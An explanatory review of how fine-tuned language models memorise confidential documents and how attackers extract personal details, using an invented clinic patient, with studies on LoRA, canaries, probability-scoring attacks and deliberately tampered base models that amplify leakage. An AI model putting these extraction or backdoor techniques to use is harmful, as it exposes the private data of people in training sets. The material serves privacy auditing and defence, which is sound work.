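# Privacy risks of fine-tuning language models on sensitive documents, and how far alignment protects them

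## Fine-tuning, sensitive documents and the ways data can leave a model

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Organisations in healthcare, law, finance and customer support use it to adapt a general model to their own work. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, describes typical uses, such as drafting documents that follow a company's templates. Microsoft offers a product for this kind of fine-tuning, Copilot Tuning.

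The texts that make a fine-tuned model useful are often confidential. Training can leave parts of them in the model, and people who query it can sometimes extract them. General models carry a similar risk for the web text they first train on, but *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) argues that researchers have overestimated this risk and that fine-tuning is the more serious case. A fine-tuning dataset is smaller, and the model trains on it last and usually for more passes.

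### From tokens to adapters

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "We referred the patient to the", "hospital" might have a high probability and "trombone" almost none. To produce text, software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it and repeats the calculation. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can yield different answers.

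The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt p and a continuation of n tokens,

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Small differences in token probability compound over the length of a passage. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the model reproduces a 50-token passage in full about 60% of the time; at 0.9, it does so about once in 200 attempts.

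The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that turn a prompt into these probabilities. Anything a model retains from training is stored in the values of its weights, not in a separate file of documents. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A confident correct prediction gives a loss near zero.

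Supervised fine-tuning applies this to pairs of instructions and model answers. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, write the loss as

L(θ) = −log f(r | c, i)

where θ stands for the weights, i for the instruction, c for any context such as earlier turns of a conversation, r for the desired response, and f for the probability that the model with those weights assigns to it. The loss covers the response only. Personal details in the response therefore shape the weights directly, while details that occur only in the instruction act indirectly. And the loss makes no distinction between style and secrets: it falls when the model assigns more probability to a patient's actual date of birth, just as it falls when the model picks up the house style.

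Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, so many organisations train an adapter instead. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). As *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes it, the original table of weights W, with d rows and k columns, stays fixed. Training adjusts two thin tables, B (d by r) and A (r by k), and the model adds a scaled version of their product BA to W. If d and k are 4,096 and the rank r is 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. That is still enough to store personal data. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026), models with rank-16 adapters reproduced email addresses and phone numbers that occurred repeatedly in the fine-tuning data.

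### A clinic and its letters

An invented example helps distinguish the risks. A clinic fine-tunes a model on 20,000 patient letters. In each training pair, the instruction is a doctor's rough notes and the response is the finished letter. The clinic then gives its staff access to the model through a chat window. One letter to a family doctor contains Anna Lindqvist's name, date of birth (3 March 1961), phone number and epilepsy diagnosis.

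A model memorises a particular piece of training data when it stores that piece in its weights. If the fine-tuned model assigns a far higher probability to a passage from Anna's letter than to a comparable passage from a letter outside the training set, it has memorised the passage, even if it never outputs it. Extraction means getting the model to output the memorised text, for instance by typing the opening of the letter and receiving the rest word for word. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) draws this distinction, treating memorisation as a property of the model and extraction as a property of its outputs.

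A model can memorise far more text than can practically be extracted from it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta whose original training data included the novel. By comparing the novel with a later book by the same author, they found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of the text. Only 12.3% would come out verbatim, with 95% probability, within 100,000 attempts. Some memorised passages were so unlikely to be generated that sampling them would take longer than the age of the universe. These passages are still in the weights, and a better querying method may extract some of them.

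In a reconstruction attack, someone who knows Anna's name tries to recover a detail about her, such as her date of birth, often by having the model score many candidate dates and taking the highest-ranked ones. Furukawa and Oprea count the attack as successful if the correct value is among the first 5, 25 or 50 candidates. They distinguish this targeted attack from untargeted extraction, which succeeds if it recovers, for example, any patient's phone number. If the model answers a question about Anna with another patient's number, the targeted attack has failed, but the other patient's number has still leaked.

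In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to learn only whether it was in the training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) defines success as a correct guess of "member" or "non-member". Someone who holds a letter about Anna could test whether it was among the 20,000 used for training, and so whether she was the clinic's patient. If the clinic treats addiction, knowing that she was a patient would come close to knowing her diagnosis.

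Noor and colleagues found only a weak connection between how easily a record can be identified as training data and how easily it can be extracted. One membership score separated training records from unseen ones almost perfectly for several models, with values above 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they used the same score to predict which training records' email addresses or phone numbers would be extracted, it reached 0.544. The two figures come from different training settings, so the size of the drop is not exact, but a clinic could not use the membership score to pick out the letters most at risk of extraction.

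### Why running text needs about 50 tokens

Fluent models produce many phrases that happen to appear in their training data. A model might continue "Thank you for referring this" with "pleasant 65-year-old woman" because doctors write that way, without having memorized any particular letter. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, before they count running text as extracted. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the common set-up, in which a tester supplies 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether the model produces the next 50. These lengths are a convention, and *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) lists earlier work with prompts of up to 500 tokens, and some with 32 tokens for both the prompt and the match.

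It is based on the multiplication above. If ordinary predictability gives each token an even chance of matching, ten tokens in a row will match about once in a thousand attempts, and fifty about once in a million billion.

Cooper and colleagues tested for memorisation in OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training data and 5,000 from entries dated later. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. It also did so for 1.84% of the later passages, which it could not have memorised, so about 24% of the apparent extractions from training passages were false positives. When the model had to complete the next 50 tokens exactly, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only later passage it completed turned out to overlap with the training data.

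If the prompt already contains a passage, even a long verbatim match doesn't show that the model memorized it, because the model can copy from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that a chat version of the same model, when asked to repeat text, reproduced unseen text as reliably as training text.

### Why a phone number needs a different test

Anna's phone number takes up perhaps ten tokens. If only 50-token matches counted as leaks, a model could give her number to every visitor and be scored as leaking nothing. Noor and colleagues therefore record a success whenever the correct email address or phone number appears anywhere in the output.

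That rule has the opposite weakness, since short details are easy to guess. An email address often consists of a name and an employer's domain, both of which may be in the prompt. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the target already appeared in the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 32 languages. For the largest model they tested, the average overlap was 0.90 when it produced the right email address and 0.50 when it did not. For phone numbers the averages were 0.85 and 0.18, and many of the successes came from prompts that contained a nearly identical number, such as a fax number. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the leakage of personal data. However, their models had learned from public web text, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a clinic trains a model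 several times over on a small set of letters.

A sound test of whether a fine-tuned model leaks a short identifier needs a baseline. Furukawa and Oprea run the same attack on the base model, before fine-tuning, and subtract its success rate from the fine-tuned model's. They also leave New York and Los Angeles out of their test on home cities, because the base model named those two for almost everyone.

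Another method is to plant a canary, an invented secret, in the training data and see how highly the model ranks it among the alternatives. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses a standard score for this:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates. Exposure is about 13.3 if the true code ranks first and 1 if it ranks 5,000th. The score can detect memorisation too weak to show in the model's answers. But it doesn't measure the probability of recovery, because a code can rank first among the candidates and still not appear when the model generates text freely.

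### Who might recover the data

The familiar attacker is an outsider, such as a visitor questioning the clinic's model if it were also on a public website. An employee without clearance is easier to overlook. Bhatt and colleagues describe a company that trains a model on personnel files and then opens it to staff who aren't allowed to read those files. At the clinic, a receptionist whom the records system bars from psychiatric letters can question a model trained on all of them. Even a receptionist who means no harm could see confidential details, because the model can include them in ordinary drafts. Bhatt and colleagues would give a model only to people permitted to read every document in its training set, which would exclude most of the staff at many clinics.

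Then there are people who hold the weights themselves, such as a hosting contractor, a partner hospital with a copy, or a thief. What each person can attempt depends heavily on access:

| Access | What it allows | Who might have it at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Reading the model's answers, as often as the service permits | A website visitor or a receptionist |
| Text and token probabilities | Scoring and ranking candidate answers, including ones the model would rarely write | A developer whose programming interface returns probabilities |
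| Weights | Computing any probability, removing outside controls, training the model further | A hosting contractor, a partner hospital or a thief |

Researchers call access through queries black-box and access to the weights white-box. Some providers offer an intermediate form of access, in which customers can fine-tune a model but not download it. These customers can do some of what a holder of the weights can do.

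An attack's success also depends on what the attacker already knows. Noor and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only the model's text output but knows the words that come just before the phone number. Furukawa and Oprea assume an attacker who can see token probabilities, and they vary what else the attacker knows, from just the target's name to the target's full record with the personal details blacked out. The success rate of an attacker who has Anna's redacted letter is a poor guide to what a stranger who knows only her name could do.

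### The alignment layer, and leaks that bypass the weights

Most deployed models have an alignment layer, which consists of the refusal training, instructions and filters that shape what a model says, as distinct from what its weights hold. Refusal training uses example answers and human ratings to make the model decline certain requests. The instructions, or system prompt, are text the developer places before the user's question, such as an order never to disclose patient details. Filters are separate programs that check questions or answers and may, for example, mask anything formatted like a phone number. Bhatt and colleagues point out that such filters cannot detect whether an answer derives from a document the user has no right to see. Refusal training alters the weights, but instructions and filters sit outside them, so anyone who runs a private copy of the model can leave those two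 out.

Some leaks come from text in the prompt, not from what the model stored in training. Many assistants retrieve documents when a user asks a question and place them in the prompt, and users also paste in confidential text. *PrivDrift* (2026) distinguishes private information in a model's parameters (its weights) from information in the current conversation. The US standards agency NIST (2025) likewise lists the extraction of training data separately from the leaking of data from user interactions. The terms used for attacks do not always make this difference clear. For example, the membership attack that Makhlouf and colleagues study tests whether a document is in a retrieval database, and it would work even if the model had never trained on the document.

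How the clinic can fix the leak depends on where Anna's number came from. If it came from a retrieved letter, the clinic can delete the letter from the database or restrict who may retrieve it. If it came from the weights, deleting the letter does not change the model. The answer looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the clinic would have to switch retrieval off, start a fresh conversation and ask again.

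## How fine-tuning stores documents in the weights

Anna's details enter the weights through the same procedure that teaches the model how the clinic lays out a letter. The training software takes a small batch of letters, has the model predict each token and computes the loss. For every adjustable weight, it then works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. These slopes together form the gradient, written ∇L. The software moves all the adjustable weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

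new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of each step. Fine-tuning on 20,000 letters in batches of 32 takes 625 steps per pass through the letters.

### One step on a rare token

Suppose Anna's letter also contains an insurance reference, ten tokens of letters and digits that nothing else in the letter predicts. Before fine-tuning, the model gives the first of these tokens a probability of 0.001, so the loss there is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. It gives the word "regards" after "Kind" a probability of 0.9, so the loss there is about 0.1.

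A model computes a score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is that token's current probability. Training therefore pushes the score up with a strength of 1 − p, which is 0.999 for the insurance reference and only 0.1 for "regards". The push is strongest where the model predicted worst, and in letters that follow one template those places are often the names, dates and numbers. After the step, the model gives the insurance reference a slightly higher probability following the same opening, perhaps 0.002 instead of 0.001.

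One such step makes no practical difference. At 0.001 per token, the whole reference has a probability of 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, and doubling every factor raises it only to about 10⁻²⁷. If later steps raise each token to 0.5, the model produces the full reference about once in a thousand attempts. At 0.9 per token, the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so sampling would produce it about once in three attempts. Greedy decoding would produce it every time, because each correct token is the most probable. The risk of extraction rises late in this process. When each token reaches 0.5, the total loss on the reference has already fallen from 69 to 7, but sampling still rarely produces it.

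Training steps on other letters change the same weights and can undo part of the gain. To see which texts stay memorised despite this, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, took a single step on one sequence, recorded the drop in its loss, and restored the original weights before moving to the next. They then fine-tuned models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights for one pass over a million short sequences from each of six sources. After this training, one of the models, Pythia 1.4B, completed 50 tokens exactly for 0.015% of sequences from general web text and 4.6% of those from the Enron emails, which a US regulator released while investigating the energy company. These figures exclude sequences the base model could already complete. In four of the six sources, sequences whose loss dropped unusually fast in the one-step test made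 up between 39% and 78% of the memorised ones.

Borkar and colleagues found that the model memorised some sequences but not others that it learned equally fast. The memorised ones usually shared many more phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data. Among fast-learned mathematical texts, the median number of these overlaps was 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the others.

### Repeated phone numbers in the Enron emails

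Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, varied how often emails appeared in the training set. They combined 14,500 ordinary Enron emails with 2,000 that contained a phone number. Half of these 2,000 appeared once, and four groups of 250 appeared two, three, four and five times respectively. They trained rank-16 adapters for two small models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-1.5B, with three passes over the data. Then they prompted each model with the text before a phone number, used greedy decoding, and counted a success only if every digit was right.

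| Model | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Four copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

With 250 numbers in each repeated group, the small dip for Llama at four copies could easily be chance.

The rates may overstate what fine-tuning added, because they include any numbers the base models could have produced without it. The emails are public, so both base models may have trained on some of them. An email may also show the same number, or a similar one, earlier in its text, a problem Luo and colleagues found in tests on web data. If the groups were otherwise alike, neither weakness explains why the rates rose from one copy to five.

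*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tried four ways of extracting personal details in Enron emails from LLaDA-8B, before and after fine-tuning. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. The methods' precision, the share of extracted details that were correct, rose from near zero before fine-tuning to between 18% and 35% after five passes through the training data.

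Repetition predicts memorisation much less well in some hospital data. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on German discharge summaries and compared how often each name occurred with how often they could extract it. Frequency accounted for less than 24% of the variation in extraction. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than frequency.

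The two experiments involved different kinds of repetition. Al Sahili and colleagues duplicated whole emails, so each copy trained the model to continue the same words in the same way, whereas a surname that recurs across hundreds of reports follows different words each time. For the clinic, duplicate letters and correspondence quoted in full are therefore a clearer danger than a common surname.

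### Passes, timing and model size

A second pass over the data repeats every document. *FictionalQA* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents, which no base model could have seen, and tested whether the models could reproduce the last 50 tokens of each. They could reproduce almost none of these endings before training, but with enough passes the strongest models memorised all of them.

How well a model memorises a document also depends on when the document appears in training. *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, placed eight copies of each invented code in the first, middle or last fifth of a training run. With a constant learning rate, median exposure rose from 3.7 for early codes to 8.7 for middle ones and 13.3, the maximum, for late ones, because later training had partly overwritten the early codes. Many training runs instead shrink the learning rate towards the end.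 Under that schedule the order reversed, with early codes scoring 8.8 and late ones 1.3, because the final steps were too small to store much.

The same study found that some secrets can increase the exposure of others. In a model that reads screenshots, codes that appeared only once had a median exposure of 4.1, which rose to 7.0 when the researchers added other codes of the same form and repeated those more often. Letters that all carry a phone number in the same place might have a similar effect, although the study did not test them.

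Larger models generally memorise more. Across Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, Borkar and colleagues found that the memorisation rate grew in proportion to N^0.39 at the low end and N^0.83 at the high end, where N is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size would raise the rate by 31% to 78%. The largest model memorised at least 93% of what the smallest did, along with much that the smallest did not. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) reports that Zeng and colleagues saw the same tendency in older models in 2024. Zeng and colleagues also found far more memorisation in summarisation and dialogue than in classification or translation, so a model that turns notes into letters may be at greater risk. The pattern has exceptions. In the hospital study, fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of names extracted from models of 8 to 12 billion weights.

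### Details the model can copy

An unpredictable detail causes a strong update, but the model needs to store the detail only if it is missing from the prompt. *Unmasking the Secret Code* compared the two cases by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to classify bank customers' queries. Some of the answers included an invented four-digit reference code. In one version of the training data, the query also contained the code, and in the other it contained a placeholder instead.

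The researchers then hid the code and tested whether each model could recall it. For the model trained with the placeholder, median exposure reached its maximum by 16 appearances. For the model trained with the code visible, it was still below 1.2 at 64 appearances, little better than chance. When the query contained a different code, this second model copied the new code every time, because it had learned to copy codes and had memorised hardly any of them.

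At the clinic, the risk to Anna's phone number therefore depends on whether the doctor's notes include it. If they do, the model can learn to copy numbers from notes into letters. If office software adds the number afterwards, so that it appears only in the finished letter, the model can predict it only by memorising it.

This reasoning assumes that the loss covers only the letter. Some training set-ups also compute the loss over the notes, so the model is trained to predict the number there, which it cannot infer from any earlier text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the two set-ups and found that computing the loss only on the answers reduced near-verbatim recovery of the training instructions in all four combinations of model and dataset. Inputs can still leak under that set-up, since the names that Szep and colleagues extracted had never appeared in a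 training answer.

### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Early evidence suggested that training fewer weights does not necessarily reduce memorisation. In 2022 Mireshghallah and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training an older type of adapter and training only the model's final layer. Training only the final layer led to the most memorisation, even though it changes few weights. The other two methods had lower and similar levels, although an adapter has far fewer adjustable weights than the full model.

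Wang and Li got a different result with LoRA. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers for ten passes, generated 1,000 texts from each model without prompting it with training text, and ran a plagiarism detector on the output. When each paper appeared 20 times in the data, the detector flagged more than half the texts from the fully fine-tuned model as paraphrases of training documents. It flagged almost none of the texts from the LoRA models, whatever the model size or the number of copies.

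Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, used a harder test. They mixed real medical records into medical question-and-answer data, included 30% of the records ten times, and prompted the models with the text before each test passage. LoRA again led to less memorisation than full fine-tuning, by up to a factor of ten, but it did not eliminate it. Much depended on the rank, which sets the adapter's size. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of 50-token passages that the model reproduced exactly was:

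| LoRA rank | Records included once | Records included ten times | Accuracy on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.31% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.31% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| 128 | 0.42% | 37.4% | 51.0% |
| 256 | 0.57% | 49.0% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.63% | 49.8% | 53.0% |

A low rank reduced accuracy by about three percentage points here and prevented nearly all the exact copying, but the benefit varied elsewhere. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, a score for near-verbatim overlap on legal texts fell from 0.55 with full fine-tuning to 0.17 with LoRA. On financial texts it fell only from 0.55 to 0.50, although Bossy and colleagues measured a drop from 0.51 to 0.11 on the same texts in a model with 3 billion weights.

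The rank-16 adapters in the Enron experiment look much worse, with a third or more of single-copy phone numbers recovered, but the tests differed. The Enron test asked for a few digits after a known prompt, while Bossy and colleagues required 50 matching tokens, and Wang and Li used no prompt from the training data. As Cooper and colleagues argue, failing to extract text with one procedure does not show what another would extract. Wang and Li leave open whether stronger attacks would succeed against LoRA.

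An adapter is also large enough to hold a clinic's confidential information. *EnronQA* (2025) deliberately trained LoRA adapters to memorise facts from Enron emails, and for many of the adapters, recall began to decline only at around 20,000 facts. In the hospital study, raising the rank eightfold did not change the total number of names extracted, but more of them were different names. A low-rank adapter is a good way to reduce the copying of long passages, but the evidence gives a clinic much less reason to rely on one to protect phone numbers.

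### Why falling validation loss does not rule out memorisation

Developers usually hold back some documents from training and track the model's average loss on them, called the validation loss. If the validation loss falls, the model is getting better at predicting texts it has not seen. If it starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, the model is overfitting, meaning that it fits the training documents at the expense of new ones. Many developers stop training at that point, but a falling validation loss does not prove that the model has memorised nothing.

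But Anna's letter is not among the held-back documents, and memorising her insurance reference need not change how well the model predicts other patients' references. Meanwhile, the model is still learning the clinic's phrases and layout, which lowers the loss on every held-back letter. The validation loss can therefore keep falling while the probability the model assigns to her reference rises from 10⁻³⁰ to 0.35.

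Experiments support this. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) found memorised secrets in models trained only until validation loss reached its minimum. When Bossy and colleagues trained on pooled data, they chose the learning rate that gave the lowest validation loss, but every fine-tuned model still reproduced test passages at more than ten times the rate measured before fine-tuning. The hospital study stopped training early, yet the number of Llama 3.2 3B outputs containing a name from the dataset rose from 945 to 4,803.

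Stopping early still helps. Bossy and colleagues found that after a certain number of steps, memorisation kept rising while accuracy barely improved, so training past that point added risk for almost no benefit. A developer has to measure memorisation separately to find that point. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) does so after every pass, by prompting the model with the openings of training samples and calculating the percentage it continues word for word.

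### Tampered base models

Everything so far assumes that nobody has tampered with the base model. But anyone can upload a model to a public repository such as Hugging Face, and an attacker can alter a model's weights before publishing it so that it leaks more of whatever the next user trains it on. The attacker takes no part in the fine-tuning and simply waits until an organisation has trained the model on its own documents and opened it to queries.

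Feng and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Privacy Backdoors* that an attacker could reconstruct individual fine-tuning examples this way, though their method requires access to the fine-tuned weights. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, used tampering to make membership inference more successful and needed only to query the model.

In *Forget to Flourish*, Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2025) also measured how tampering affects extraction. They fine-tuned ordinary and tampered versions of Llama 2 7B, then tried to recover 500 training texts from each, given the first fifth of every text. With full fine-tuning, tampering raised the number of recovered news texts from 93 to 177, and of texts with personal details from 8 to 32. The attack recovered many more of the texts with personal details when they were repeated in the training data: 245 when they appeared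 five times, and 430 when they appeared fifteen times. Membership inference on the personal data also improved, from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

These extraction tests assumed that the attacker already knew how each text began, both when tampering with the model and when querying it. LoRA weakened the attack considerably, with 18 news texts and 5 texts with personal details recovered from the tampered model. LoRA may not weaken other attacks, however. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested a different form of tampering, aimed at users' questions in the training data, and its best-of-ten match score for Qwen2.5-7B was 63.1 with LoRA and 63.5 without.

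That attack failed when the loss covered the answers but not the questions. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* found that this protected less well against its own form of tampering, which still increased recovery of the questions' meaning in all four combinations it tested. In Rashid and colleagues' experiments, differential privacy with a privacy budget of 10 reduced the number of recovered texts from 19 to 4, but it also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

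Rashid and colleagues call their attack stealthy because it hardly changes validation perplexity, a measure derived from the validation loss, where lower is better. This is true for the news texts, where perplexity rose from 16.0 to 16.3. On the data with personal details, the difference was visible: after full fine-tuning, perplexity was 11.0 for the tampered model and 9.2 for the clean one. But the clinic would see this difference only if it also fine-tuned a clean copy of the same model, and if it had a clean copy from the original developer, it would have no reason to use the tampered one.

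## How personal details are recovered by querying a fine-tuned model

Suppose someone wants to find out which city Anna Lindqvist lives in. They have never seen her letter, but they can query the clinic's model and see token probabilities. They write a text that includes what they know about her and stops just before the name of her city, then rank the possible continuations by probability. If fine-tuning has linked Anna's name to her city, that city should rank higher than it otherwise would, even if the model would rarely name it in an ordinary answer.

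Furukawa and Oprea score each candidate C, such as a city name, by adding the logarithms of its token probabilities:

ℓ(C | prompt) = log P(c₁ | prompt) + log P(c₂ | prompt, c₁) + …

The scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means a more probable candidate.

### Why the most probable answer can be wrong

Say that after a prompt with Anna's name, Chicago scores −2.0 and Tulsa −4.0. Chicago is then about seven times as probable as Tulsa. But web text mentions Chicago constantly, so it might score well after anybody's name. To check, the attacker asks for a city again with a prompt that names nobody:

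| Candidate | With Anna's name | Without a name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | −2.0 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| Tulsa | −4.0 | −7.0 | +3.0 |

Anna's name makes Tulsa about 20 times more probable and leaves Chicago almost unchanged, so Tulsa is the better guess. Furukawa and Oprea write this correction as

score(C) = ℓ(C | prompt about the person) − ℓ(C | generic prompt)

The correction assumes that the model has only partly learned the link between Anna and Tulsa. If its probabilities fully reflected the clinic's letters, Chicago would still be the better guess. Fine-tuning on a small set of letters seldom changes the probabilities that much, because the model keeps most of what it learned from its far larger original training data.

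The idea is older than its use in privacy attacks. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) applied it to multiple-choice questions. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "U.S. of A." a lower one, because that spelling is rare. Dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a generic prompt, which is the same as subtracting the logarithms, raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%. But on a test of choosing the right continuation for a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%.

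An attacker can also compare the fine-tuned model with a base model. Li and Wang (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, used this comparison to recover whole answers from fine-tuning data, assuming the attacker has part of the matching instruction. Where the text could continue in different ways, their method compares the continuations from the two models and selects the one more likely to come from the fine-tuning data. On average, this improved reconstruction by about 10% over simply letting the fine-tuned model generate the answer. The method works with any reasonably capable base model, but works better with the one the developer fine-tuned. Furukawa and Oprea assume the attacker lacks that model, so they take both scores from the fine-tuned model.

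Either way, the attacker needs token probabilities. Li and Wang checked 14 companies that offer access to language models, and all but one provided these probabilities or planned to.

### Right answers that the search discards

An attacker could score every large American city, but there are too many possible email addresses to list. The attacker therefore has to build candidates for such details token by token. Beam search, a common method, keeps only a fixed number of the most probable unfinished strings at each step, so it can discard the right answer before it is complete. When recovering a date, for example, it may drop "12/3" because "12/1" is more probable, even though the full date "12/31" is more probable than "12/11".

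Furukawa and Oprea's method, COVA, lets the pool of unfinished candidates grow before cutting it back, and discards strings that don't fit the format of the detail being sought. The improvement was large for cities. Given only a person's name, COVA had the right city among its top 50 candidates in 15.7% of attempts on their medical data, compared with 6.9% for beam search and 8.6% for repeated sampling. A clinic that tested its own model with beam search could therefore miss more than half of the cities a better search would find.

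The subtraction contributes less to these results than the Tulsa example suggests. Furukawa and Oprea apply it only to the ten highest-ranked cities and the twenty highest-ranked dates. They don't apply it to email addresses, which depend too much on the person's name for a generic prompt to be useful. The subtraction can move a city from the top ten into the top five, but it cannot bring a new city into the top 50, so COVA's advantage at that cut-off comes entirely from the search.

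### Medical and legal conversations with invented people

To measure what fine-tuning adds, Furukawa and Oprea needed personal details that could not have been in any base model's training data. They started with real medical and legal questions from Reddit and the answers people had given. They then used a language model to extend each exchange with requests that involve personal details, such as drafting an email to a doctor or finding a nearby hospital. The details belong to invented people, each of whom appears in two or three conversations on average. Most of the invented email addresses contain extra digits or letters, so knowing a person's name is not enough to guess the address.

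The details appear in the assistant's answers, where the training loss applies to them directly. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and kept the version with the lowest validation loss, reached after five passes through the data. They then varied what the attacker knows besides the name. For the medical data, the table shows how often the right answer was among the top 50 candidates and the gain over the base model in percentage points.

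| Known besides the name | City, base model | City, fine-tuned | City, gain | Date of birth, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1% | 15.7% | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| A few keywords about the symptoms | 12.2% | 19.8% | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| A summary of the symptoms | 12.1% | 20.0% | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Background such as age, gender and race | 12.4% | 20.9% | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| The typical content and format of the records | 7.6% | 22.3% | 14.7 | 0.2 |
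| The person's record with personal details removed | 8.0% | 22.6% | 14.6 | 2.6 |

Given the name alone, the fine-tuned model had the right email address among its top 50 candidates in 15.9% of attempts, compared with 7.9% for the base model, a gain of 8.0 points. The gain was 9.8 points with keywords and 11.8 with the redacted record.

The second-to-last row is the most worrying for the clinic. This attacker knows only the person's name and fills the prompt with a generic complaint, such as a headache, written in the style of the training records. For cities, this worked as well as having the person's own redacted record. Anyone who has received a letter from the clinic knows what its letters look like, so an attacker may not need to know much about Anna.

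Adding unrelated examples was less useful. Furukawa and Oprea placed eight public pairs of names and details before the question, a technique earlier researchers had used to extract public data. With COVA and the medical data, this cut the success rate for cities from 15.7% to 5.0% and for email addresses from 15.9% to 8.0%. On the legal data, it also reduced the rate for email addresses but raised the rate for cities from 36.0% to 41.9%.

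The fine-tuned model hardly leaked dates of birth. There are about 29,000 dates in 80 years, so 50 random guesses would include the right one about 0.17% of the time. With the name alone, the model's success rate was 0.19%, which is no better than chance. Giving the model the person's age and other background raised this to 1.5%, but an attacker who knew the exact year of birth could reach about 14% without any model by guessing 50 of the 365 possible days. Only the redacted record led to a result that suggests some memorisation, and it was only 2.6%. A date may be harder to recover because every digit has to be right and, unlike an email address, it has no connection with the name.

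### What a place in the top 50 is worth

A success at this cut-off means that the right answer is somewhere in a list of 50 candidates. Suppose an attacker knows only the names of 100 people and wants their email addresses. The attacker gets 5,000 addresses, of which about 16 are right, and can't tell from the lists which 16. About eight of those would also have been on the base model's lists. If the attacker keeps only the top five candidates for each person, about five of the 500 addresses are right.

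Such a list is useful only to someone who can check the candidates. An attacker can send a message to 50 addresses, or compare them with a stolen customer list. If a login page locks after five wrong dates of birth, the correct date has to be among the top five candidates. With the name alone, this happened for 0.1% or less of dates in both datasets. Someone who already suspects that Anna lives in Tulsa needs only to see that Tulsa scores unusually well.

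The base model gets some answers right without fine-tuning, and subtracting its success rate shows what fine-tuning added. When the attacker had the name and a few keywords, the fine-tuned models had the right city in the top 50 for 34.2% of attempts on the legal data and 19.8% on the medical data. The base model reached 32.6% on the legal data, where more of the people live in a few common cities, and 12.2% on the medical data. Fine-tuning therefore added more on the medical data (7.6 percentage points) than on the legal data (1.6), even though the legal model had the higher overall rate.

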